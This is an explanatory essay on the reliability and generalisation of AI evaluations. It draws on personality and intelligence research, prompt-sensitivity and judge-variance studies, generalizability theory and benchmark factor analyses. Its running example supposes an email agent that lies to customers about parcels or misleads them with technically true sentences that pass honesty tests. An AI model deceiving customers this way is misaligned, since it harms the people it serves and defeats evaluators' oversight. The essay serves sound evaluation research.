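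The researchers tested whether these profiles were more than chance by dividing each child's encounters into two sets and correlating the profiles from each set. If each child had only a general level of aggression plus random variation, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. So two children can be equally aggressive overall but differ predictably in when they become aggressive. Averaging over situations would hide this difference.

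These figures are modest, and they vary a lot between behaviours. When the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, the average correlation was 0.48 for verbal aggression but 0.08 for whining, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Each child's correlation is calculated from at most five points, so any one child's profile is uncertain.

A profile can help predict behaviour in a new setting if the setting shares the features that matter. A child who lashes out after a warning can be expected to do so in both woodwork and the dining hall. Similarly, the email company might learn more by sorting its test messages by whether the truth would cost the company money, or whether the customer could check the answer, than by whether they are about parcels or refunds. The company would still have to find out which features affect the model, and those may not be the ones that people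 notice.

Mischel and Shoda attribute the profiles to a stable network of expectations, goals, feelings and ways of interpreting events, different parts of which are activated in different situations. This would be a mechanism of the kind Boyd had in mind, though it produces behaviour that differs consistently between situations instead of uniform behaviour. Computer simulations of such networks generate both stable averages and stable profiles, so the theory could be right, but other mechanisms might produce the same results.

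### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson measured people many times in their ordinary lives, and first published studies of this kind in 2001. Participants carry a small device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate from 1 to 7 how well their current behaviour fits each of five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. The ratings give each person a distribution on every trait, with a centre and a spread.

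Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other, and about as much as their emotions did. But people's averages were stable, typically correlating at about 0.9 from one week to another. The supporters of traits and the supporters of situations were therefore both partly right, because traits predicted a person's typical week much better than their behaviour at a given moment.

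Later studies support the finding that one person's behaviour varies widely from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* followed more than 900 people for six days and found that this share ranged from 16% for extraversion to 26% for agreeableness and neuroticism. The difference between traits may come partly from the wording of the questions, since "quiet" and "talkative" describe a passing moment more easily than "distrustful" and "trusting" do.

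The aggregation formula connects these shares with Fleeson's 0.9. If 25% of the variance lies between people, two randomly chosen moments will correlate at 0.25. With five reports a day, a week has 35 moments, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.92 between weekly averages. We should therefore expect people's averages to be very stable even when their single moments are hard to predict.

The variability of a person's behaviour can also be a stable characteristic. Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies, and Diener and Larsen found that people who were more consistent between one pair of situations tended to be more consistent between others. An evaluator who reports only a model's average would miss differences in variability. Two models could both lie in 5% of test cases on average, while one stays near 5% in every situation and the other ranges from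 0% to 40%.

An unresolved objection is that weekly averages may depend on people's situations as well as on the people themselves. People go back to the same jobs, families and friends, so their mix of situations also stays much the same from week to week. Someone who moves to a new country may have a different average even if they still react to particular situations in the same way.

### Why ability looks different

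Mischel acknowledged in his 1968 book that intelligence might be an exception to his conclusions. Spearman had found in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others and to be better at telling musical pitches apart. He explained these correlations by a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

Current data show the same pattern. In *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test*, Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed the scores of 930 people who took 14 tests at about age 70. The tests ranged from vocabulary to spatial puzzles and processing speed. The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance in scores, and every test correlated with it at 0.4 or higher.

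Yet a component of this size doesn't require high correlations between individual tests. If all 14 tests correlated equally, a correlation of only 0.34 would produce it, which is close to Mischel's ceiling for behaviour. Each test score is an average over many questions under standard conditions, while a single act of honesty is not, so the comparison probably overstates how consistent ability is relative to behaviour. Ability stands out more clearly for its stability over time than for its consistency across tests.

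The best evidence comes from Scotland, where schools gave nearly every pupil born in 1921 the same intelligence test, the Moray House Test, on 1 June 1932. In 1947 they gave it to pupils born in 1936. *Cohort Profile Update* (Taylor, Pattie and Deary, 2018) reports that the two surveys covered 87,498 and 70,805 children, respectively. Researchers later retested 550 people from the first survey at about age 79 and 1,091 from the second at about age 70.

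The wording, instructions and time limits were identical. Deary and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between scores at 11 and at 79 in both groups. The people who returned had survived, stayed in contact and agreed to take part, so they don't represent all the original children. Still, a test lasting less than an hour predicted a good deal about people's rank 68 years later.

Average scores changed with age, so a score at 11 did not directly predict a later score. Among people born in 1936 who took every test in old age, the average was 51.6 at age 11, 66.7 at 70 and 63.0 at 79, out of a possible 76. Two people with equal scores at 70 could also have different prospects for a reason the test didn't measure. People with a gene variant called APOE e4 scored about the same as others at 11 and at 70, but at 90 they averaged 44.0 points against 53.7 for the rest, partly because more of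 them developed dementia.

Self-rated personality is fairly stable as well. *Beyond Stability* (1992) cites year-to-year correlations, corrected for measurement error, of 0.995 for IQ, 0.98 for extraversion and neuroticism, and 0.93 for people's opinions of themselves. If these figures multiplied from year to year, the correlations after ten years would be 0.95, 0.82 and 0.48. The cited figures apply to adults, whereas infants' test scores have rarely correlated above 0.30 with their IQ at preschool age.

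These personality figures don't contradict Mischel, because people answer a questionnaire by summarising their behaviour over many situations. Someone can describe themselves as extraverted every year and still be silent in most seminars. The contrast with ability isn't absolute. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* argues that cognitive performance also varies between occasions in ways worth studying, which a single test session can't reveal.

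### What carries over to models

The aggregation formula is algebra, so it applies to models as well as to children, wherever its assumption of equal correlations is roughly true. But the correlation used in it has to be measured in models, because a correlation of 0.23 between human honesty tests is no evidence that a model's honesty tests will correlate at that level.

Hartshorne and May could not repeat a test under identical conditions, because children remember earlier tests and grow older. A model without stored memory starts each run in the same state, so evaluators can repeat a situation exactly, or change one word and keep everything else the same. They can therefore measure an "if this, then that" profile far more precisely than the observers at the camp could. But a thousand runs of one prompt still count as one situation, so k in the formula remains 1.

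A hundred copies of a model with the same instructions and settings have the same profile, so a company can learn about all of them by testing one. But if a sales target leads one copy to lie about a late parcel, the others will probably lie too. A hundred employees have different profiles, so some may lie while others admit the mistake.

Human personality tests also assume that the person who comes back next week is the same person who took the test. A paragraph of text can change a model's habitual conduct, and psychology has no close parallel to this. An operator can tell a model to act as a cautious clerk in the morning and a pushy salesman in the afternoon. A model's score on a personality test may therefore describe only the persona it was enacting (the character it takes on in a conversation, by default or on instruction).

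The Scottish results depend on a life history that models lack. A person of 79 has the same body, and many of the same memories, as at 70. A model with fixed parameters doesn't age, but its successor may have learned from different data by a different method, so there is no reason to expect an annual stability like 0.995 between versions. People also help create their own situations, as Mischel and Shoda point out, and this helps keep their average behaviour steady, whereas an operator can move a model from casual chat to a company mailbox overnight.

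Finally, every correlation in this research describes a population. The Scottish surveys tested almost every child born in a given year. Studies of AI test whichever models are available, and a few developers build most of them, often from related data and with similar methods. Thirty models from three developers therefore provide much less independent evidence than thirty unrelated people.

Scores on two honesty tests may also correlate across models only because some developers train more carefully for both than others do. The general factors that researchers find in model benchmarks may likewise come only from differences in how developers train their models.

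## How much does a score move when only wording or chance changes?

Before the email company asks whether a test result applies to its mailbox, it needs to know whether repeating the same test would give a similar result. If someone ran the honesty test again tomorrow on the same version of the model, the score would probably change a little, because chance affects which tokens the software samples. The score might also have been different with other cases, different wording or another grader.

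### Running the same test twice

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. Two runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. The hardware processes many requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

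Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran open models at this setting in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. Repeating a run changed at most 7% of the answers in three multiple-choice sets, but 49% in a set of numerical questions about tables. When they processed questions one at a time, two runs of 200 questions gave identical answers.

Repeatable answers can also mislead. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero hides how uncertain the model was. Suppose a model assigns 51% probability to the token that begins a truthful reply and 49% to the one that begins a lie. At temperature zero, it will tell the truth every time in the test, but it will do so only about half the time when it later handles email with ordinary sampling.

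Test software can hide the variation too. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), models graded the same answers several times, but at first the service returned a stored copy of an earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

With enough cases, chance differences between runs mostly cancel out. If a model lies in about a quarter of 1,500 cases, two runs will rarely differ by more than three percentage points, even if chance decides each case independently.

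### Choosing other questions

A score can estimate a model's accuracy on the questions in the test or on the wider pool of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Repeated runs give a better estimate of benchmark accuracy but can't show how the model would do on questions the test omits.

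Published margins of error often cover only the variation between repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 tasks to carry out by typing commands, and its leaderboard margins reflect only how much results vary when an agent repeats those tasks. By these margins, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are clearly different. When Messing recalculated the margins to allow for other tasks and harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The narrower margins are correct for someone who cares only about those 89 tasks in that harness.

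### Changing the wording

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied prompt formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. According to Messing, these choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Later work also found large effects from paraphrasing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023.

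*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with similar changes. It altered the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typing errors, surrounding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, adding a persona or emotional phrase, or paraphrasing the question. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the cases they judged still contained all the crucial information. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst variant of each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

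| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases. Even two nearly equal models changing places counts as an altered ranking, so these changes may be minor.

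Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in individual answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. D is the question, P is the wording, and E means an average. The first part measures how much success differs between questions, and the second how much it differs between wordings of the same question. The second part made up about half the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The second part also includes differences due to chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

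These shares don't mean that wording determines half of a model's score. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and that chance applies independently each time a question is reworded. The second part would then account for all the variance, yet the total score would usually stay within 2.5 points of 80%, because rewording gains about as many correct answers as it loses. The company can therefore get a fairly stable average from a model whose reply to any one customer depends heavily on how the customer writes.

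Some of the sensitivity in older studies came from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. They first used rigid scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for an answer in a fixed format, and then asked a language model whether each response matched the correct answer. With the model's judgments, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the versions fell from 28 points to 0.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The average rank correlation between versions for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

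Messing tested four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that wording. Marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share of error due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

Newer models seem less sensitive to paraphrase and layout than the figure of 76 points suggests, though the studies used different tests and scoring methods. But typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score nearly as much as Qwen3-32B's. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to reason step by step, the most damaging errors still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 otherwise. The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

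Giving models tools can make comparisons between them more sensitive to wording, even when the tools improve accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked six open models about molecules and gave them programs that calculate the answers. They measured the accuracy gap between two models under five wordings and took the difference between the largest and smallest gap. The median difference was 17 points when the models had to request the calculation and 2 points when the prompt already contained the result, mainly because some models used the tool under one wording but not another. When the three model families tested used their own tool-calling format, wording no longer had a detectable extra effect on the molecule questions. An email agent could similarly look up the order when a customer asks "where is my parcel?" but guess when the customer writes "still nothing here".

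Rewording a propensity test may change the incentive it is supposed to apply. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far a confident assertion in the prompt moved models' answers. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points, depending on which of three phrasings the prompt used. When the testers paraphrased the prompts in Twi, a Ghanaian language, Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing the target answer fell from 70.8% to 4.2%. With so few phrasings, it is hard to tell whether the model is erratic or the phrasings apply different amounts of pressure.

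Consistent results on one prompt do not guarantee the same results on a similar prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to select genes for further study from identical data. A model's selections barely changed when it ran the same prompt again, but they did change between two prompts that differed slightly in emphasis.

### Changing the grader

Many evaluations use language models as judges, and these judges disagree with one another. Messing examined 141 replies by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models rated each reply as safe or unsafe, following several versions of the instructions. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most disagreement was over the few borderline replies.

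Judges were the main source of uncertainty in the overall safety rate. Differences in their general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty, disagreements about particular replies for 16.7%, and differences in how they responded to the instructions for 12.4%. The choice of replies accounted for 20.8%. A developer could therefore report a higher safety rate by switching to a more lenient judge, without changing the model.

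Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Anand had judges choose the better of two answers in both orders, and systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. That effect is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published comparisons of this type that Anand collected. Testers can remove most of this bias by using both orders.

### How many prompts and repeats does a claim need?

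Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational testing, analyses all these sources of variation together. It treats a score as a sum of separate effects and estimates how much variance each contributes. A decision study then uses the estimates to predict how reliable a test would be with more questions, prompts, judges or repeats.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, collected suitable data. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each prompt. One of the prompts was a plain instruction, five used strategies such as giving an example or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and four made small edits such as adding spelling mistakes. Software rated the originality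 of the ideas, and fluency was the number of ideas. The score of model m on prompt p in run r is

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr,

where μ is the overall average, α_m the effect of the model, β_p the effect of the prompt, (αβ)_mp their interaction and ε_mpr the variation between runs.

| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
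| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeat runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

An interaction means that a prompt helps some models more than others. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality with the "most creative person" prompt but as low as 11th with other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt.

If every model gets the same prompts, a prompt that raises all scores equally doesn't affect their order. The coefficient for comparing models therefore leaves out the general effect of the prompt:

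Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/n_p + σ²_ε/(n_p n_r)).

Each σ² is the variance from one source, n_p is the number of prompts, and n_r is the number of runs per prompt. The result is roughly the correlation expected between two such tests of the same models using different prompts from the same pool. When there is only one condition to average over, the formula reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula. For originality, one prompt and one run give 40.9/(40.9 + 12.1 + 10.6), or 0.64.

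To estimate each model's own score, testers also have to count the general effect of the prompt as error, which adds σ²_p/n_p to the denominator. Haase and colleagues don't report these coefficients, but readers can calculate them from the variances they do report.

| Prompts × runs per prompt | Originality: comparing models | Originality: each model's own score | Fluency: comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
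| 1 × 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 1 × 100 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 5 × 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 10 × 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

For originality, two prompts with one run each give a slightly better comparison of the models than a hundred runs of one prompt. Repeated runs help more with fluency, where chance plays a larger part, but ten prompts with one run each still do better than a hundred runs of one prompt. Researchers often want a coefficient of at least 0.8. For originality, reaching that takes three prompts to compare models and six to estimate each model's own score.

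These numbers would change with other prompts. The four small edits produced about the same originality as the plain instruction, so most of the prompt variance came from the deliberate strategies. A test that used only paraphrases would need fewer prompts. Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so it is unknown how the models would compare on uses for another object, such as a brick.

The same calculation shows when extra questions stop helping. If a single judge scores everything, the coefficient can't rise above

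σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mj),

where σ²_mj is the variance from judges favouring different models. Adding questions reduces the other errors but not this one. Anand estimated the limit for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from scores that judges gave on a scale of 0 to 5. With six recent judge models, it was 0.798, so a single judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of questions, while five judges could do it with 30. When three additional judges, one of them deliberately weak, joined the pool, the limit fell to 0.60 and the requirement rose to 25. In a smaller experiment in which judges chose between two answers, the limit was 0.986.

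The coefficient also depends on which models testers compare, because σ²_m is smaller when the models are similar. When Anand included only ten leading models, differences between models made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets. A test that easily separates a strong model from a weak one may therefore be of little use for choosing between two strong models.

The email company may only want to know how often its chosen model lies. The uncertainty in that rate is

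Var = σ²_i/N + σ²_p/V + σ²_ip/(NV) + σ²_ε/(NVR),

for N cases, V wordings of the standing instructions and R runs of each combination. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model lies in 20% of replies and that the variances are 900 for cases, 25 for wordings, 275 for their interaction and 400 for runs, in squared percentage points.

| Cases | Wordings | Runs | Standard error of the lie rate |
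|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 10 | 5.3 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Ten times as many cases or runs would barely reduce the error, but using five wordings would halve it. Jo and Wilson warned about this problem with repeating a single phrasing, and Messing illustrated it with a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Margins of error calculated from one judge and one prompt should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78% of the time.

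A small pilot can show where to spend the budget. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judgement per reply. Running every combination of five versions and three judges eight times would have cost 120 times as much as a single judgement and cut the error by only another 5%.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

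Averaging across prompts or judges removes the errors that differ between them but not the errors they all share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned.

The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the observers' ratings. Combining the models' ratings, or using only lessons on which several models agreed, often made the ratings match pupils' learning less well. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models shared a mistaken standard for good teaching, perhaps because of similar training data, and that agreement between them reinforced it. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only about 15% of the variation in error. Estimates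 of pupils' learning are imprecise, and all the lessons came from fourth- and fifth-grade classes in the United States. Still, the result shows why agreement between judges can't replace checking their ratings against the outcome that matters.

The email company could face the same problem with a test that counts a reply as dishonest only if it contradicts what the model believes. An agent might write that the parcel "has not yet left our warehouse" without mentioning that the company forgot to send it. Every sentence would be true, so the agent would pass under any wording, with any number of repeats and with any judge who applied the definition correctly.

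## Do capabilities carry over from one test to another?

The company would need a different test to catch an agent that misleads customers with true sentences, because repeating the old one only measures the same thing more precisely. It has a similar problem with capabilities, because the agent must read long threads, find the right customer order and use its tools in the right sequence, but the company will usually know only how the model scored on published benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. Those scores help only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others.

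### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set of 17 and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another about 77% of the time. For benchmarks from different categories, the figure is about 75%. For human behaviour, a correlation at Mischel's ceiling of 0.3 gives a figure of 60%.

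In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved factors that could produce the correlations between benchmark scores. They kept only factors that accounted for more variance than factors from random data of the same size. One factor met this criterion, and it accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores. Every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76, so it accounts for at least 0.76², or about 58%, of the variance on each.

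Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of a more varied set of benchmarks, including computer use, video and a factory-building game. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. Most models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. This may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

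These shares are higher than the 39% that Deary and colleagues found for 14 human tests, but the comparison is unfair because the people in that study were all about 70 years old, while the models differ greatly in size and age.

### From an index to a predicted score

Epoch AI expresses the general dimension as one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark has a curve of the same shape as the success curve for single tasks:

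expected score = σ(a(C − d)).

Here C is the model's index, d is the benchmark's difficulty (the index at which a model should score 50%), and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates the indices and curves together from the available scores and requires at least four scores per model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

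Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an index of 150 should score σ(1), or 73%, and one with an index of 140 should score 27%. With a steepness of 0.5, the predictions would be 92% and 8%. Near 0% and 100% the curve is almost flat, so models with very different indices get nearly the same score.

The index can therefore predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, as long as other models have. A new benchmark has no curve yet, so before the email company could use the index to predict results in its own mailbox, it would have to run several models with known indices on a sample of its messages.

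Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its general index and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are expected because the index uses those same benchmark scores. The index can be too low for a specialised model and too high for one whose developer has optimised for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for them more aggressively. It also publishes separate indices for some fields. A model with a general index of 155 might have a mathematics index of 160, meaning it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

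### Models released years apart

Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on which models researchers include. Suppose two old models score 10 and 20 on benchmark A and 20 and 10 on benchmark B, and two new models score 70 and 80 on A and 80 and 70 on B. Within each generation, the model that scores higher on A scores lower on B. Yet the correlation across all four models is 0.95, because the new models score far higher than the old ones on both benchmarks.

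Epoch AI gives METR's data as an example of this risk. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has published results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

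To remove this effect, researchers can fit a trend to each benchmark's scores over time and analyse how far each model falls above or below it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar correction to newer data, a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. The correction reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

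The correction also removes the real progress developers have made in building better models over time. The corrected figures are still more useful to the email company, because it is choosing among models available today. They suggest that a general factor exists among models of the same age but is weaker than it appears in the pooled data.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in scores on an open leaderboard was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, each of which affects the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on left-out benchmarks better than methods that derive capabilities from size and scores alone.

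The number of models in a study can also overstate how much evidence it provides. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but many were fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the data, though these factors did not explain why some questions remained correlated. The origin of a submission accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did. "Origin" covers differences in training and documentation as well as who submitted the model, so the 9% is not the effect of individual contributors alone.

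### Is the general factor breaking up?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. In the last period, developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

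Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. Their scores can vary along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. The average correlation was −0.24, mostly because of the arithmetic of the subtraction. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. Five remainders that add up to exactly zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The result is therefore weak evidence that models trade one skill against another.

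Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science (0.59), and scores in school arithmetic with scores on short programming tasks (0.53). These correlations may not last, since the first fell from 0.92 among the 2023–24 models to 0.13 among models from the next six months.

The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, points out a deeper limitation of factor analysis. It finds only abilities in which the tested models differ. If every model in the sample can follow a long email thread, or if none can, that ability won't appear as a factor, however much the email agent depends on it. The number of factors therefore changes with the models and benchmarks, and studies have found one, two, three and eight.

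### What a single number leaves out

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely distinguishable from noise. Its weights were positive for tests of computer use and office work, and negative for tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". A company that chose an email agent by the general index would ignore this difference, even though the agent has to work with tools.

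Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks measure something that a general index misses. These benchmarks stand in for paid work, such as professional assignments, command-line tasks and customer conversations. Zhu used two tests and set the criteria before the analysis.

In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. By the chosen criterion, a second factor would have needed a size of 1.57 to stand out from random data, and the largest candidate reached 0.91.

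The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81%, a small improvement but larger than chance would explain. The simple average did better than the factors with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall.

The two results are compatible because a second dimension can be too small to stand out among 96 configurations and still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, so they didn't capture anything specific to paid work.

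Even the better predictions had a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations, which could easily reverse the order of two similar models. Zhu still used the other three economic benchmarks as predictors when hiding one, so the result doesn't show how well academic benchmarks alone would predict paid work, which the email company would need to know.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

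Existing benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but predictions for an untried task differ. Suppose the company wants its agent to read drivers' notes written in a private shorthand, and no developer has trained a model for this. In the deep world, the model's general index and the difficulty of the task would be enough to predict its performance well. In the contingent world, the index mostly reflects developers' work on other tasks, so a model with a high index might fail at the shorthand while one with a lower index does better.

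If the deep explanation is right, general capability has the kind of mechanism that Boyd's account of property clusters requires. Under the contingent explanation, the cluster would last only while developers kept investing in all the capabilities in it.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, which they would need less if general improvement were enough. This spending doesn't settle the question, though, because the specialised training might also improve performance on many other tasks.

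A better test would be a new benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If the deep view is right, models' scores on it should follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make models seem less general than they are.

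Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by adapting three tests from human neuropsychology. In the first, the model completes a 3 × 3 grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it knows to be empty. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without notice.

Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, as the deep view predicts. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher. It is also unclear whether the models struggled with the reasoning or with seeing the pictures.

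### Predicting from the demands of a task

If an untested task may not follow the general dimension, evaluators can try to predict performance from what the task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It applies Voudouris and colleagues' proposal that testers should measure a task's features before running the model.

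ADeLe works in three steps.

- **Rating the tasks.** Experts defined 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention, comprehension, knowledge of various sciences and the time a person would need. For each one, a written rubric describes what makes a task more or less demanding. Zhou and colleagues used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks.
- **Fitting a profile.** The model attempts the items. For each demand, the testers plot its success rate at every level. The resulting curves show how much of each demand the model can usually handle.
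- **Predicting a new item.** A statistical program, called an assessor, learns how the model's success depends on the ratings and on how easy an answer is to guess. It can then estimate the chance of success on a new item from its ratings.

Answering a customer's email might require almost no specialist knowledge but a lot of attention to a long thread. If a model were excellent at science but poor at attention, ADeLe would predict a high risk of failure on this task, while a single index would hide the weakness.

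The ADeLe Team argues that the method also gives a more stable scale than Epoch AI's index, because the rubrics stay the same when new models appear. New data can slightly change the index's values for old models. The company could also rate its own emails before any model had answered one.

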